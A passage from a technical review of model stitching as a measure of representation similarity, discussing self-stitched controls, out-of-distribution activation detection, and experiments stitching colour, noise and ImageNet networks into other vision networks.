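|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.1 | 51.7 | 49.1 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |
| 6 | 54.3 | 55.8 | 49.4 | 56.4 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| 10 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| 14 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 65.7 | 69.6 | 65.3 |
| 18 | 69.1 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 66.2 |
| 22 | 69.6 | 71.8 | 67.3 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 65.0 |

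(Other tables in the same paper give 59.8% and 61.1% for the two-layer network from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 at layers 6 and 10.)

In the top row, how similar the two networks appear depends heavily on the stitching layer's capacity. A linear classifier on intact SigLIP2 is 53.5% accurate. DINOv2's second layer looks like a very poor substitute for SigLIP2's with a linear stitching layer, where the penalty is 27.4 points, but almost interchangeable with it when the stitching layer is a two-layer network, where the penalty is 1.8 points. In the opposite direction, the same change of stitching layer changes the penalty by only 3.5 points. Klabunde and colleagues note more generally that both the design of the stitching layer and its position affect how similar two networks appear.

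Mai and colleagues rank the LoRA block as the most expressive of the three stitching layers, but it gave the best result in only one of the twelve comparisons and did worse than the linear layer in ten. They suggest that stitching benefits from a controlled mismatch, which leaves the sender something to add.

A simpler explanation is that a transformer block adds its input to its output, so a block with small trainable additions can't easily carry out the general change of coordinates that a linear layer makes in one step. Each can compute functions that the other can't, so the rule that a larger family of functions never raises the smallest loss doesn't apply, because it requires the larger family to contain the smaller one. A more flexible layer may also overfit with 14,260 training pictures.

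### The same layer inside a single network

Many of these stitched networks outperformed both networks they came from. With the two-layer stitching network, SigLIP2 followed by DINOv2 beat the linear classifiers on both intact networks at every join, and DINOv2 followed by SigLIP2 did so at every join from layer 6 on. In the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, such a result would have counted as a negative penalty, and so as a sign that the sender was superior.

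The self-stitched control, which inserts the same module into a single network, changes the interpretation of the results. The table shows accuracy on satellite images for networks joined after layer 22, with the self-stitched networks on the diagonal. Mai and colleagues did not report results for CLIP with DINOv3.

| Sender | Into DINOv2 | Into SigLIP2 | Into CLIP | Into DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
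| DINOv2 | 69.9 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 71.9 | 69.3 |
| CLIP | 64.0 | 62.9 | 60.7 | – |
| DINOv3 | 72.0 | 72.4 | – | 69.0 |

Here too, the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. CLIP's activations stitched into DINOv2 give 64.0%, compared with 46.7% for the classifier on intact DINOv2. That is a penalty of −17.3 points, which would make CLIP's representation much better than DINOv2's. Compared with self-stitched DINOv2, the penalty is +5.9 points. Nearly all of the apparent success came from the stitching module, which had learned about satellite pictures.

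The stitched network beat both of its self-stitched controls in 31 of the 40 cases that Mai and colleagues tabulate, which cover every pair joined after layers 6, 14, 18 and 22. CLIP was the sender in five of the nine exceptions. Networks with CLIP as the sender still beat both controls with either receiver when joined after layer 14, but not after layers 18 and 22. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak sender may discard information that the task needs and that the receiver can't recover. CLIP did very well as a receiver. SigLIP2 followed by CLIP after layer 18 reached 73.2%, the highest accuracy for any pair.

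The control is less convincing at early joins. With the module after layer 6, self-stitched DINOv2 reached 41.5%, compared with 46.7% for the intact network, and self-stitched SigLIP2 reached 50.5%, compared with 53.5%. A module that passed the activations through unchanged would have done better, so something went wrong in training, perhaps overfitting or a poor training signal through the many frozen layers. At that join, SigLIP2 followed by DINOv2 is 3.3 points ahead of the better control, but only 0.3 points ahead of intact SigLIP2.

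The control also differs from the real stitches in its first training stage, which trains the module to reproduce the receiver's final features. When a network is stitched to itself, the module can do this perfectly by passing the activations through unchanged. This might help explain why, in every row of the table, the sender's activations did worst in the sender's own later layers.

### Similar or complementary

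Mai and colleagues interpret a result above both controls as a sign that stitching combines the strengths of two networks. If they are right, the extra accuracy doesn't measure similarity. Replacing a network's early layers with an identical copy would only match the self-stitched score, so exceeding that score requires the sender's representation to contain usable information for the task that the receiver's own representation lacks. The networks must also be compatible enough for that information to survive the receiver's later layers. A high score therefore reflects both similarity and difference, and accuracy alone can't separate them.

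The clearest evidence for this comes from stitching layers that Mai and colleagues trained without labels, only to make the stitched network's final features match SigLIP2's. They then trained a linear classifier on those features. A perfect match would have given SigLIP2's own accuracy of 53.5%, but with DINOv2 as the sender and a join after layer 10, the classifier reached 56.1%. The stitching layer had no labels to learn the task from, so the improvement probably came from information in DINOv2's activations that remained because the match was imperfect. The stitched network beat SigLIP2 at three of the six joins in this direction, but never did with SigLIP2 as the sender.

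Mai and colleagues also checked which satellite pictures each network got right. The table compares the fully trained stitched networks, joined after layer 22, with the two self-stitched controls. It leaves out pictures that all three networks got right or all three got wrong.

| DINOv2 control | SigLIP2 control | SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | DINOv2 into SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 116 right, 33 wrong | 77 right, 72 wrong |
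| Right | Wrong | 78 right, 86 wrong | 116 right, 48 wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 47 right | 54 right |
| Right | Right | 40 wrong | 52 wrong |

SigLIP2 followed by DINOv2 got 163 pictures right that the DINOv2 control got wrong, and got 126 wrong that the control got right. The net gain is 37 pictures out of 1,612, or 2.3 percentage points. If each model were equally likely to be the correct one on each of these 289 pictures, the standard deviation of the difference would be 17 pictures, so the gain is a little over two standard deviations. On its own, this is modest evidence, though Mai and colleagues found gains on other datasets too.

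The table also shows that the stitched network mostly follows its sender. Of the 149 pictures that only the SigLIP2 control got right, the stitched network got 116 right with SigLIP2 as the sender but only 77 with SigLIP2 as the receiver. Of the 164 that only the DINOv2 control got right, it got 116 right with DINOv2 as the sender and 78 with DINOv2 as the receiver. On the animal species, however, the stitched networks followed DINOv2, the stronger network there, whichever network was the sender.

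At layer 22 of 24, the receiver contributes only two layers, and each adds its result to its input and passes on the sum. Much of the sender's information could therefore reach the final classifier even if those layers did nothing useful with it. As with a stitch just before a linear classifier, the score may then depend more on the sender than on how well the two networks fit together. The accuracies at that join are consistent with this. Whatever the receiver, they range from 60.7% to 64.0% with CLIP as the sender and from 68.9% to 72.4% with any of the others. Replacing the receiver's last two layers with untrained ones would show how much the trained ones contribute.

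Accuracy also does not rank senders by how similar they are to the receiver. When DINOv2 was the receiver, its own activations, the most similar possible, gave 69.9% accuracy. SigLIP2's gave a higher accuracy, 72.2%, and CLIP's gave a lower one, 64.0%.

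## Why even simple stitching layers join distant layers

In a trained image classifier, early layers respond to generic features such as edges, while the last layers gather the images of each class into a cluster. If stitching measured similarity, a layer should be easiest to replace with one at about the same depth. Hernandez and colleagues tested this and found that a late layer could replace almost any earlier one.

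### Late layers feeding early ones

Hernandez and colleagues trained small ResNets with ten to eighteen layers on CIFAR-10. Each network had four stages of one or two residual blocks, which allows $2^4=16$ designs, and every trained network was more than 90% accurate. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs of designs, joining every block of the sender to every block of the receiver.

They expected each sender layer to match one or two nearby layers in the receiver. In a grid with the sender's layers as rows and the receiver's as columns, the high accuracies would then lie along the diagonal. Instead, they filled the whole triangle below it. Layer $i$ of a sender with $I$ layers could replace layer $j$ of a receiver with $J$ layers, at an accuracy near 90%, whenever

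$$
\frac{j}{J}\le\frac{i}{I}
$$

The same triangle appeared between ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34. Stitches from early layers into much later ones did worse. When either network was untrained, accuracy was low except at some joins where the untrained network supplied only a few layers, much as in Bansal and colleagues' control.

Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which concerns information. Late layers may keep more of the detail that an early layer of the receiver expects than researchers think, since the usual assumption is that each layer discards some. Or the lost detail may not matter, because the task needs only the class, which the stitching layer can pass on.

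The other explanation, called the hacking hypothesis, is that the stitching layer produces activations that differ from the expected ones but still lead to the right answer. These activations might represent a generic set of a class's most salient features, or they might resemble an adversarial example, an input altered to trigger a particular output.

Both explanations could be true, since a stitching layer could carry only the class and encode it in activations that the receiver never produces. The sizes of the arrays make this likely for the most distant joins. To join a 4×4 grid to a 32×32 one, Hernandez and colleagues copied each value into an 8×8 square and then applied a 1×1 convolution. The receiver's early layers therefore got at most 16 different vectors spread over 1,024 positions, whereas a normal picture would give them fine detail.

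To test the hacking hypothesis, they measured how far the stitching layer's output was from the receiver's own activations. For comparison, they trained other stitching layers to match those activations directly. They expected the layers trained on the task to have errors many orders of magnitude larger. In the groups of stitches they tabulated, the average error was about 2 to 1,000 times as large, which they considered inconclusive.

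Their directly matched layers never gave accurate stitched networks, even though they trained these layers for thirty epochs and the layers trained on the task for only four. They suggest that training without the task gives a layer no information about which directions it needs to get right.

### Two checks on identifying layers

Balogh and Jelasity tested this anomaly systematically. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten ViT-Tinys to classify CIFAR-10 pictures. ViT-Tinys are small vision transformers with 12 blocks and 192 numbers per token. The networks of each type differed only in their random start. The ResNets averaged 93.6% accuracy and the transformers 88.9%.

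A sensible measure of similarity should pass two checks. Within one network, each layer should be most similar to itself. Between two networks of the same design, each layer should be most similar to its counterpart at the same depth. Kornblith and colleagues had used this second check to compare indices. Balogh and Jelasity trained each stitching layer on the task for 30 epochs, starting from a direct match. They scored direct matching both by the stitched network's accuracy and by the error remaining at the join. They also included projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which averages the canonical correlations, giving more weight to those that account for more of the representation.

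The table shows how often each measure picked the correct layer. The last row gives the rate expected from random guessing among 8 ResNet blocks or 12 transformer blocks.

| Measure | Itself, ResNet | Itself, ViT | Counterpart, ResNet | Counterpart, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, error at the join | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
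| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Guessing | 12.50% | 8.33% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

With task loss matching, 51 of the 80 ResNet blocks and 29 of the 120 transformer blocks were most similar to themselves. The other measures scored perfectly, but they could not have failed, because CKA between a representation and itself is 1 by definition and the Procrustes distance is 0. Failing such an easy check is still a serious problem for task loss matching.

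The second check is harder, and other methods besides task loss matching also do badly on it. PWCCA did no better than guessing with either architecture. On the vision transformers, even CKA found the counterpart only about a third of the time, probably because neighbouring blocks are so alike. The low transformer scores in the last column are therefore weak evidence against task loss matching in particular.

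For one ResNet-18 stitched to itself, Balogh and Jelasity published the relative accuracy for all 64 pairs of blocks. The table gives a selection.

| Sender block | Into block 1 | Into block 2 | Into block 4 | Into block 6 | Into block 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
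| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The triangle appears again. Near-ties also seem to cause part of the failure on the first check. All the scores for block 8 as sender round to 1.00, so a few test pictures can determine which is highest. A score that can hardly rise above 1 will often fail to identify a single best match. But near-ties don't explain the bottom-left value, which would mean that the last block is fully interchangeable with the first.

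Balogh and Jelasity also stitched a vision transformer trained on ImageNet to itself. They trained each stitching layer for only five epochs because of the compute required, but distant layers still scored as highly similar.

### Detecting abnormal activations

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the stitching layer was producing out-of-distribution activations, meaning activations unlike any that the receiver's own early layers produce on normal pictures. For each layer they studied, they trained a separate network to detect such activations.

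The detector takes a layer's activations $a$ as its input. It first learns to classify the pictures from the receiver's normal activations. It has one output $f_c(a)$, called a logit, for each class, and these outputs also define an energy:

$$
E(a)=-\ln\sum_{c}e^{f_c(a)}
$$

The energy is about −25 if one logit is 25 and the other nine are 0, and −2.3 if all ten are 0. In a second stage of training, the detector learns to give normal activations an energy below −25, and to give an energy above −7 to the activations that the receiver produces for a separate collection of random images. A higher energy therefore indicates a more foreign activation. Balogh and Jelasity used a complete ResNet-18 or ViT-Tiny body as the detector because smaller detectors could classify activations from deep layers but couldn't tell normal activations from foreign ones.

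They then compared the energies of stitched and normal activations and reported the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups completely. These are the values for the same stitches as in the previous table.

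| Sender block | Into block 1 | Into block 2 | Into block 4 | Into block 6 | Into block 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The last block can replace the first with no loss of accuracy, but the detector completely separates its stitched activations from normal ones. Results were similar for both architectures, within and between networks. Stitched activations looked normal mainly when an early layer replaced itself or its counterpart.

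Differences in array size don't explain the result. Transformer layers all have the same size, and Balogh and Jelasity also built a ResNet with arrays of the same height and width throughout. They could still stitch its distant layers, and the activations were still abnormal.

The most surprising results come from blocks stitched to themselves. Each of these stitching layers started as the identity map, which gives the receiver exactly its normal activations. Training on the task moved some of these layers away from the identity, and for block 6 the AUROC reached 0.89. Because the two representations are identical here, abnormal activations show only that the training objective doesn't keep activations normal, not that the sender and receiver differ.

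With direct matching, accuracy was high only when the activations were normal. Every stitching layer trained on the task had started from a direct match, so Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failed checks to that training.

### Why training drifts

A small example shows why the identity map doesn't survive training. Suppose there are two classes, and the receiver uses a single number at the join as its logit $z$. A positive logit gives the correct class, and the cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$. The receiver's early layers produce $z=1$ for every picture, so the network makes no mistakes, but its loss is 0.313. Now insert a stitching layer that multiplies the number by $s$, starting at $s=1$:

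| Multiplier $s$ | Logit | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.127 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00005 | 100% |

The slope of the loss at $s=1$ is −0.27, so gradient descent increases $s$, and the loss keeps falling however large $s$ becomes. The later layers then receive values that the early layers never produce, while accuracy stays the same.

Mistakes limit this growth, because a larger logit increases the loss on a wrong answer. If one picture in ten had a logit of −1, the best multiplier would be $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. But networks usually classify nearly all their training pictures correctly, so the limit is high.

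The effect depends on training with true labels, as Balogh and Jelasity did. With the receiver's own probabilities as soft labels, the target in the example would be 0.73 instead of 1, and $s=1$ would already be optimal. When a layer is stitched to itself, training on soft labels would therefore give no reason to move away from the identity map. When two different layers are stitched, soft labels constrain only the final output, which many abnormal activations could still produce.

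Exaggerated activations may also explain the low AUROCs at block 7, which were 0.29 when the block was stitched to itself and 0.10 when block 8 was the sender. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the stitched activations had lower energies than normal ones. Larger logits lower the energy, so the detector can miss activations that are abnormal only because they are too strong, and may understate how far stitched activations drift from normal ones during training.

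### Sensitivity and specificity

Direct matching passed the self-similarity check and mostly avoided abnormal activations, but a good measure should also respond to differences that matter for a task. To assess this, Balogh and Jelasity adapted two tests from *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021). A measure is sensitive if it detects changes that affect what a representation can do, and specific if it is unaffected by other changes.

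Ding and colleagues first tried both ideas informally on BERT, the text encoder. For sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components, smallest first, and trained a linear probe on what remained to judge whether film reviews were positive. They counted a change as detected once a measure put the damaged representation further from the original than two networks with different random starts are from each other. At the last layer, the measures needed very different amounts of damage:

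| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (initially 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so CKA did not detect the loss of more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. PWCCA instead failed on specificity, because it measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs with different random initializations than between the seventh layer and any other layer of a single BERT.

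Ding and colleagues then made the comparison quantitative. From a collection of representations, they took the one with the highest probe accuracy as a reference, $A$. For every other representation $B$, with $F$ the probe accuracy and $d$ the dissimilarity according to the measure, they computed

$$
|F(A)-F(B)|\qquad\text{and}\qquad d(A,B)
$$

The score is the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if both put the representations in the same order. The Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure. No measure did well at predicting some differences between networks on unusual inputs, such as corrupted pictures.

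Balogh and Jelasity ran the tests on ResNet-18s and ViT-Tinys trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or SVHN (photographs of house numbers). To test sensitivity, they reduced the rank of late layers in steps, down to one. To test specificity, they compared all the blocks of networks trained from different random initializations. The table shows the lowest and highest rank correlations (Spearman's $\rho$) across the six combinations of dataset and architecture.

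| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching, accuracy | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Direct matching, error at the join | 0.75 to 0.91 | about 0 to 0.98 |
| CKA | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.72 to 0.86 | about 0 to 0.99 |

The accuracy of a directly matched network had the highest correlation in six of the twelve cases and came close to the highest in the other six. The Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues had favoured, showed no significant correlation in the specificity test for transformers trained on SVHN.

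Balogh and Jelasity conclude that direct matching is a good compromise between structural and functional similarity. The comparison favours it somewhat, because both the probe and the stitched network are scored by classification accuracy, while CKA and the Procrustes distance don't use the classes. These two tests didn't include task loss matching, so they don't show how it would compare. In the earlier layer-identification check, using the accuracy of direct matching identified the right counterpart for only two thirds of the ResNet blocks, well behind CKA. Direct matching also penalizes errors that the receiver would ignore.

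### What a failed stitch means

Despite their criticism, Balogh and Jelasity think task loss matching can still provide evidence of a *lack* of functional similarity. This is plausible, because if even such a lenient method can't make the sender's representation work, the receiver probably can't use it.

This inference requires training to find something close to the best permitted map, and training often fails to do so. For the stitch from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 after layer 2, training on the task from a random start gave only 25.1% accuracy. Mai and colleagues reached 51.7% with the same two-layer stitching network by matching final features first, so a suitable map existed. Starting from a direct match can also fail. The directly matched layer reached 49.4% with a new linear classifier on the final features, but training it further on the task left the stitched network at 33.1%, so that training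 apparently damaged the layer.

For some joins, poor optimisation isn't a concern. After the last block of a ResNet-18, only averaging over the grid and a linear classifier remain. The logits are then an affine function of the stitching layer's weights, so the cross-entropy is convex in those weights and has no poor local minima. The relative accuracy of 0.40 from block 1 into block 8 is therefore close to the best any permitted map could do, which shows that an affine map can't extract the classes well from the resized activations of the first block. The first block's output still contains the information, since the next seven blocks normally extract the classes from it.

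The join itself can also cause a failure. In *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) stitched networks that tell jets produced by top quarks from ordinary jets. Jets are the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The networks are scored by background rejection, the number of ordinary jets for each one wrongly accepted when the network accepts half of the top-quark jets. One network, ParT, takes the momentum of every particle and scores 291. Lund-ParT has the same architecture but takes a summary of how the jet branched, which omits most of the particles, and scores 136.

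A jet's particles and its branchings are lists of different lengths, so Rai and Ganguly compressed the whole jet to one vector of 128 numbers at the join. This compression lowers accuracy even when a network is stitched to itself. The approximate scores below are for ParT as receiver and are calculated from the fractions Rai and Ganguly report.

| Join after block | ParT into itself | Lund-ParT into ParT |
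|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 128 |
| 2 | 118 | 132 |
| 3 | 162 | 133 |
| 4 | 206 | 135 |
| 5 | 269 | 136 |

At the first join, ParT keeps only 29% of its score even when given its own representation, so a low score there can't be evidence of dissimilarity. At the fifth join, the same procedure preserves 93% of ParT's score with its own activations, but the score with Lund-ParT's activations is only 136, so the procedure is no longer a good explanation for the low score.

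Rai and Ganguly stitched Lund-ParT's activations into ParT and, as a control, into Lund-ParT's own later layers at the same depth, where they scored between 120 and 134. The activations scored at least as high in ParT, so the shortfall from 291 comes from what Lund-ParT's representation leaves out, not from a mismatch between the networks. The low score is evidence about the sending network here because the control rules out the main alternative explanation.

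The starting point of training needs a similar control. When Athanasiadis and colleagues compare two versions of stitching, they start both from the same kind of direct match, so that a difference in the results can't come from how training started.

Balogh and Jelasity acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. It covers two small architectures and only image classification, and they ran the analysis of abnormal activations only on CIFAR-10. Even this took about 40,000 stitching layers, 130 detectors and more than 1.5 years of computing time on a single graphics processor. They argue that one bad case is enough to show that a method is unreliable. That is reasonable if the claim being tested is that high accuracy always means similar representations. But they say it is unclear how general the problem is and how it depends on task difficulty and network complexity.

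## Stitching networks that use different information

Hernandez and colleagues, like Balogh and Jelasity, joined layers at different depths. Smith and colleagues joined networks of the same architecture at the same depth, but varied the features each network used to tell the classes apart. They consider two representations similar only if both capture the same patterns in the input, which they call informational similarity. By this standard, a network that identifies birds by shape and one that identifies them by plumage could represent different things even if they agreed on every photograph.

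The distinction matters because of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. A network that has only seen cows in fields may learn to recognise grass and then fail on a cow at the beach. If stitching can't tell this network from one that recognises cows, a successful stitch doesn't rule out this failure. Smith and Marcu had already argued in a 2024 workshop paper, *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, that two networks can make the same predictions from very different information. The experiments below come from the 2025 conference paper.

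### Training networks on colour or shape

Smith and colleagues needed networks whose features they knew, so they trained them on images made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They drew each digit in white on a background of one of ten colours, and varied each colour by about 10% between pictures so that no network could memorise exact values. They controlled what a network could learn by changing which parts of the picture correlated with the label.

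| Training set | Picture | Label | Feature that predicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Digit on the colour that belongs to it | Digit | Colour and shape |
| Digit | Digit on a random colour | Digit | Shape |
| Colour | Random digit on a colour | Colour | Colour |
| Colour-Only | Plain colour, no digit | Colour | Colour |

The networks trained on the last three sets are here called the shape network, the colour network and the plain-colour network. All were ResNet-18s. On the correlated pictures, where every 0 has a red background and every 1 a green one, the intact shape network is 97.8% accurate and the colour network about 100%. Training on the correlated pictures alone could have produced either network, if the network had happened to learn only shape or only colour.

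### Colour senders in a shape receiver

Smith and colleagues used the shape network as the receiver and trained each stitching layer on the correlated pictures. They used the same kind of layer as Bansal and colleagues and tried five joins, one before each of the four residual blocks and one before the final classifier. At all five joins, the stitched network was more accurate than the intact shape network when the colour network was the sender. The plain-colour network, whose training data contained no digits, also passed the stitching test.

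This could happen in two ways. The stitching layer could turn each colour into activations that the receiver classifies as the matching digit, or the colour network could let the digit's shape through even though it never learned to use shape. The second is quite likely at the first join, where only one convolution and a pooling step come before the cut. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that information could leak this way and designed their next experiments to exclude it.

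The result was much the same in VGG19, an older convolutional network without residual connections. In a small LeNet-type network, with a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale digits, the result depended on the depth of the join. With a colour sender, the stitched network scored about 77% at the two early joins and over 97% at the two later ones, while the intact receiver scored 88.2% on the same pictures.

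Making the stitching layer sparser didn't help to distinguish stitches between different representations from stitches between identical ones. Smith and colleagues added $\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|$ to the loss, where $\theta_i$ are the stitching layer's parameters, and compared a colour network stitched to a shape network with the colour network stitched to itself. At $\lambda=0.01$, both stitched networks were at least 99.9% accurate at all six joins tested. At $\lambda=0.1$, both got worse, but the colour-to-shape network was more accurate than the colour-to-colour network at four of the six joins.

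Smith and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the receiver. They estimated the rank of the activations (roughly, the number of independent directions they occupy) in its first layer after the join. When the join came before the second or third residual block, the rank clearly differed depending on whether the sender was the shape network or a network trained on the correlated pictures, although both senders passed the stitching test. However, stitching the shape network to itself also changed the rank, which weakens this evidence of a difference.

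### Each representation better than the other

If a sender that improves a receiver counts as having the better representation, then swapping sender and receiver can make each of two representations look better than the other. These are the accuracies Smith and colleagues measured on correlated pictures, averaged over five runs, with the networks joined before the first residual block.

| Network | Intact | As sender to the shape network | As receiver from the shape network |
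|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Shape | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Plain-colour | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

The plain-colour network's activations raise the shape network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, a penalty of −2.1 points. The shape network's activations raise the plain-colour network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, a penalty of −29.9 points.

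Stitching the shape network to itself already raises its accuracy to 99.5% (second row), which explains most of the first improvement. Its early layers probably still carry colour, which the stitching layer can learn to use because colour and digit are now correlated. The plain-colour sender is only 0.4 points ahead of this self-stitched control, which Mai and colleagues later made a standard part of their comparisons. The plain-colour network's baseline is low because it had not been trained on white digits. The contradiction therefore counts against ranking representations by the raw penalty, but less clearly against a ranking that subtracts what the stitching layer gains by itself.

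### Removing the digits

Smith and colleagues took the digits out of the pictures to rule out leaked information about shape. The receiver was a network trained on greyscale MNIST, with 99.0% accuracy on its own task. The sender was a plain-colour network, and they trained and tested the stitching layer on plain colours, with red standing for 0, green for 1 and so on. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every join. Since the pictures contained nothing resembling a digit, the receiver's later layers can't have used information about shape.

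They then replaced the sender with artificial activations. For each of the ten classes, they drew a random point with as many coordinates as the receiver has activations at the join. Before the second residual block, that is 3,136 coordinates (64 channels on a 7×7 grid). They added a little random noise to each point to make 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples per class. They trained the stitching layer to feed these activations into the shape network, and the stitched network again matched or beat the intact receiver.

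The noise was less reliable with VGG19. It worked when the receiver was the shape network, but results varied widely when the receiver had learned colours. In the worst case, different random initialisations of the stitching layer gave accuracies between 40% and 80%.

### ImageNet, birdsong and noise

Smith and colleagues repeated the experiments with ResNet-50s on harder tasks. One receiver was trained to identify ten kinds of bird from spectrograms of recordings (pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time). The sender was trained on ImageNet, and the stitching layer had to match ten ImageNet classes to the ten birds. They also stitched ImageNet networks in both directions with a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, and fed 1,000 clusters of noise into an ImageNet network. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the stitched network classified correctly on its first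 guess, for each position of the join.

| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Stylized | 58.39 | 58.61 | 61.53 | 65.31 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized to ImageNet | 10.61 | 11.23 | 17.60 | 30.26 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet to birdsong | 15.40 | 19.00 | 25.00 | 46.20 | 75.60 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
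| Noise to ImageNet | 4.77 | 4.11 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 |

(One passage in the paper describes the birdsong network as the sender. But 77.98% is the birdsong network's own accuracy, and the baseline is the receiver's.)

The noise result is the most striking. When the networks are joined before the third block, most of the ImageNet network is still to come, and it sorts meaningless activations into 1,000 categories far more accurately than it sorts photographs. The stitch fails at the first two joins. Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might have made it work, since they trained every stitching layer for 20 epochs and didn't tune the settings.

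The birdsong result is weaker. The stitched network passes on top-1 accuracy only at the join before the final classifier, where stitching is equivalent to a linear probe. The 88.40% there measures how well a linear classifier can separate ten ImageNet classes using an ImageNet network's final features, and the birdsong network does not contribute to it. One join earlier, the stitched network falls about two points short. It passes there on top-5 accuracy, with 98.6% against 96.07%, but random guessing among ten classes would already score 50%.

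Stitching a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on Stylized ImageNet succeeds in only one direction. The ImageNet network, which relies heavily on texture, works as the sender from the third block on. When the Stylized ImageNet network is the sender, every stitch falls short of the stricter baseline, as described earlier. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the stylized network's modest accuracy on its own task, which leaves its classes less well separated.

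### Shifted labels and borrowed decoders

Smith and colleagues also stitched a network to itself. They cut a network trained on greyscale digits, inserted a stitching layer and trained the layer with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. Accuracy fell when the layer was inserted early in the network, but matched the intact network's when it was inserted late. In the one network tested with all nine possible shifts, the results were similar for each. In networks trained on plain colours, the stitching layer sometimes produced the shift perfectly even when it was placed before the first block.

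An intact network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently, or it couldn't tell them apart. If a successful stitch meant that the activations on either side represented the same thing, this network's 7 and 8 would have the same representation. The experiment shows that the stitching layer can pair the classes in any order the labels specify, but not that the sender and receiver hold different information, since they are the same network.

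The last case involves autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short code with an encoder and rebuild it with a decoder. Smith and colleagues trained one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Both autoencoders used codes of 128 numbers. They connected the clothing encoder to the digit decoder.

Since a shoe has no correct digit, they needed a rule for pairing the two collections. One version paired classes, such as bags with zeros, and then paired pictures at random within each class. The other matched the translated clothing codes in each batch one-to-one with digit codes so that the total distance was as small as possible, and trained the stitching layer to reduce that distance. Both versions turned pictures of clothes into recognisable digits, and stitching from an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 also produced recognisable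 digits. The class pairing gave blurrier digits, probably because random pairing trains the stitching layer towards the average of a class.

Smith and colleagues judged these pictures by eye and gave no score. The outcome is also less surprising than the classification results, because the decoder turns any code that resembles its own into a digit, whatever the code came from, and the second version trains the stitching layer to produce such codes.

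### Separate clusters

Smith and colleagues give one explanation for all these results. If the sender's activations form a well-separated cluster for each class, the stitching layer can map each cluster to activations that the receiver assigns to the right class, as in the earlier derivation with class centres. This works regardless of what information the sender used to form the clusters.

They tested this by spreading out the noise clusters. For a join before the third residual block of a ResNet-18, accuracy fell as the clusters grew:

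| Receiver | Intact | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.9 | Radius 0.99 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 98% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Plain-colour network | 100% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 96.6% |

The same meaningless noise can pass or fail the test with the digit network, depending on the radius chosen. Reducing the number of clusters also made stitching easier. With only two clusters, the ImageNet network reached 100% within one epoch of training.

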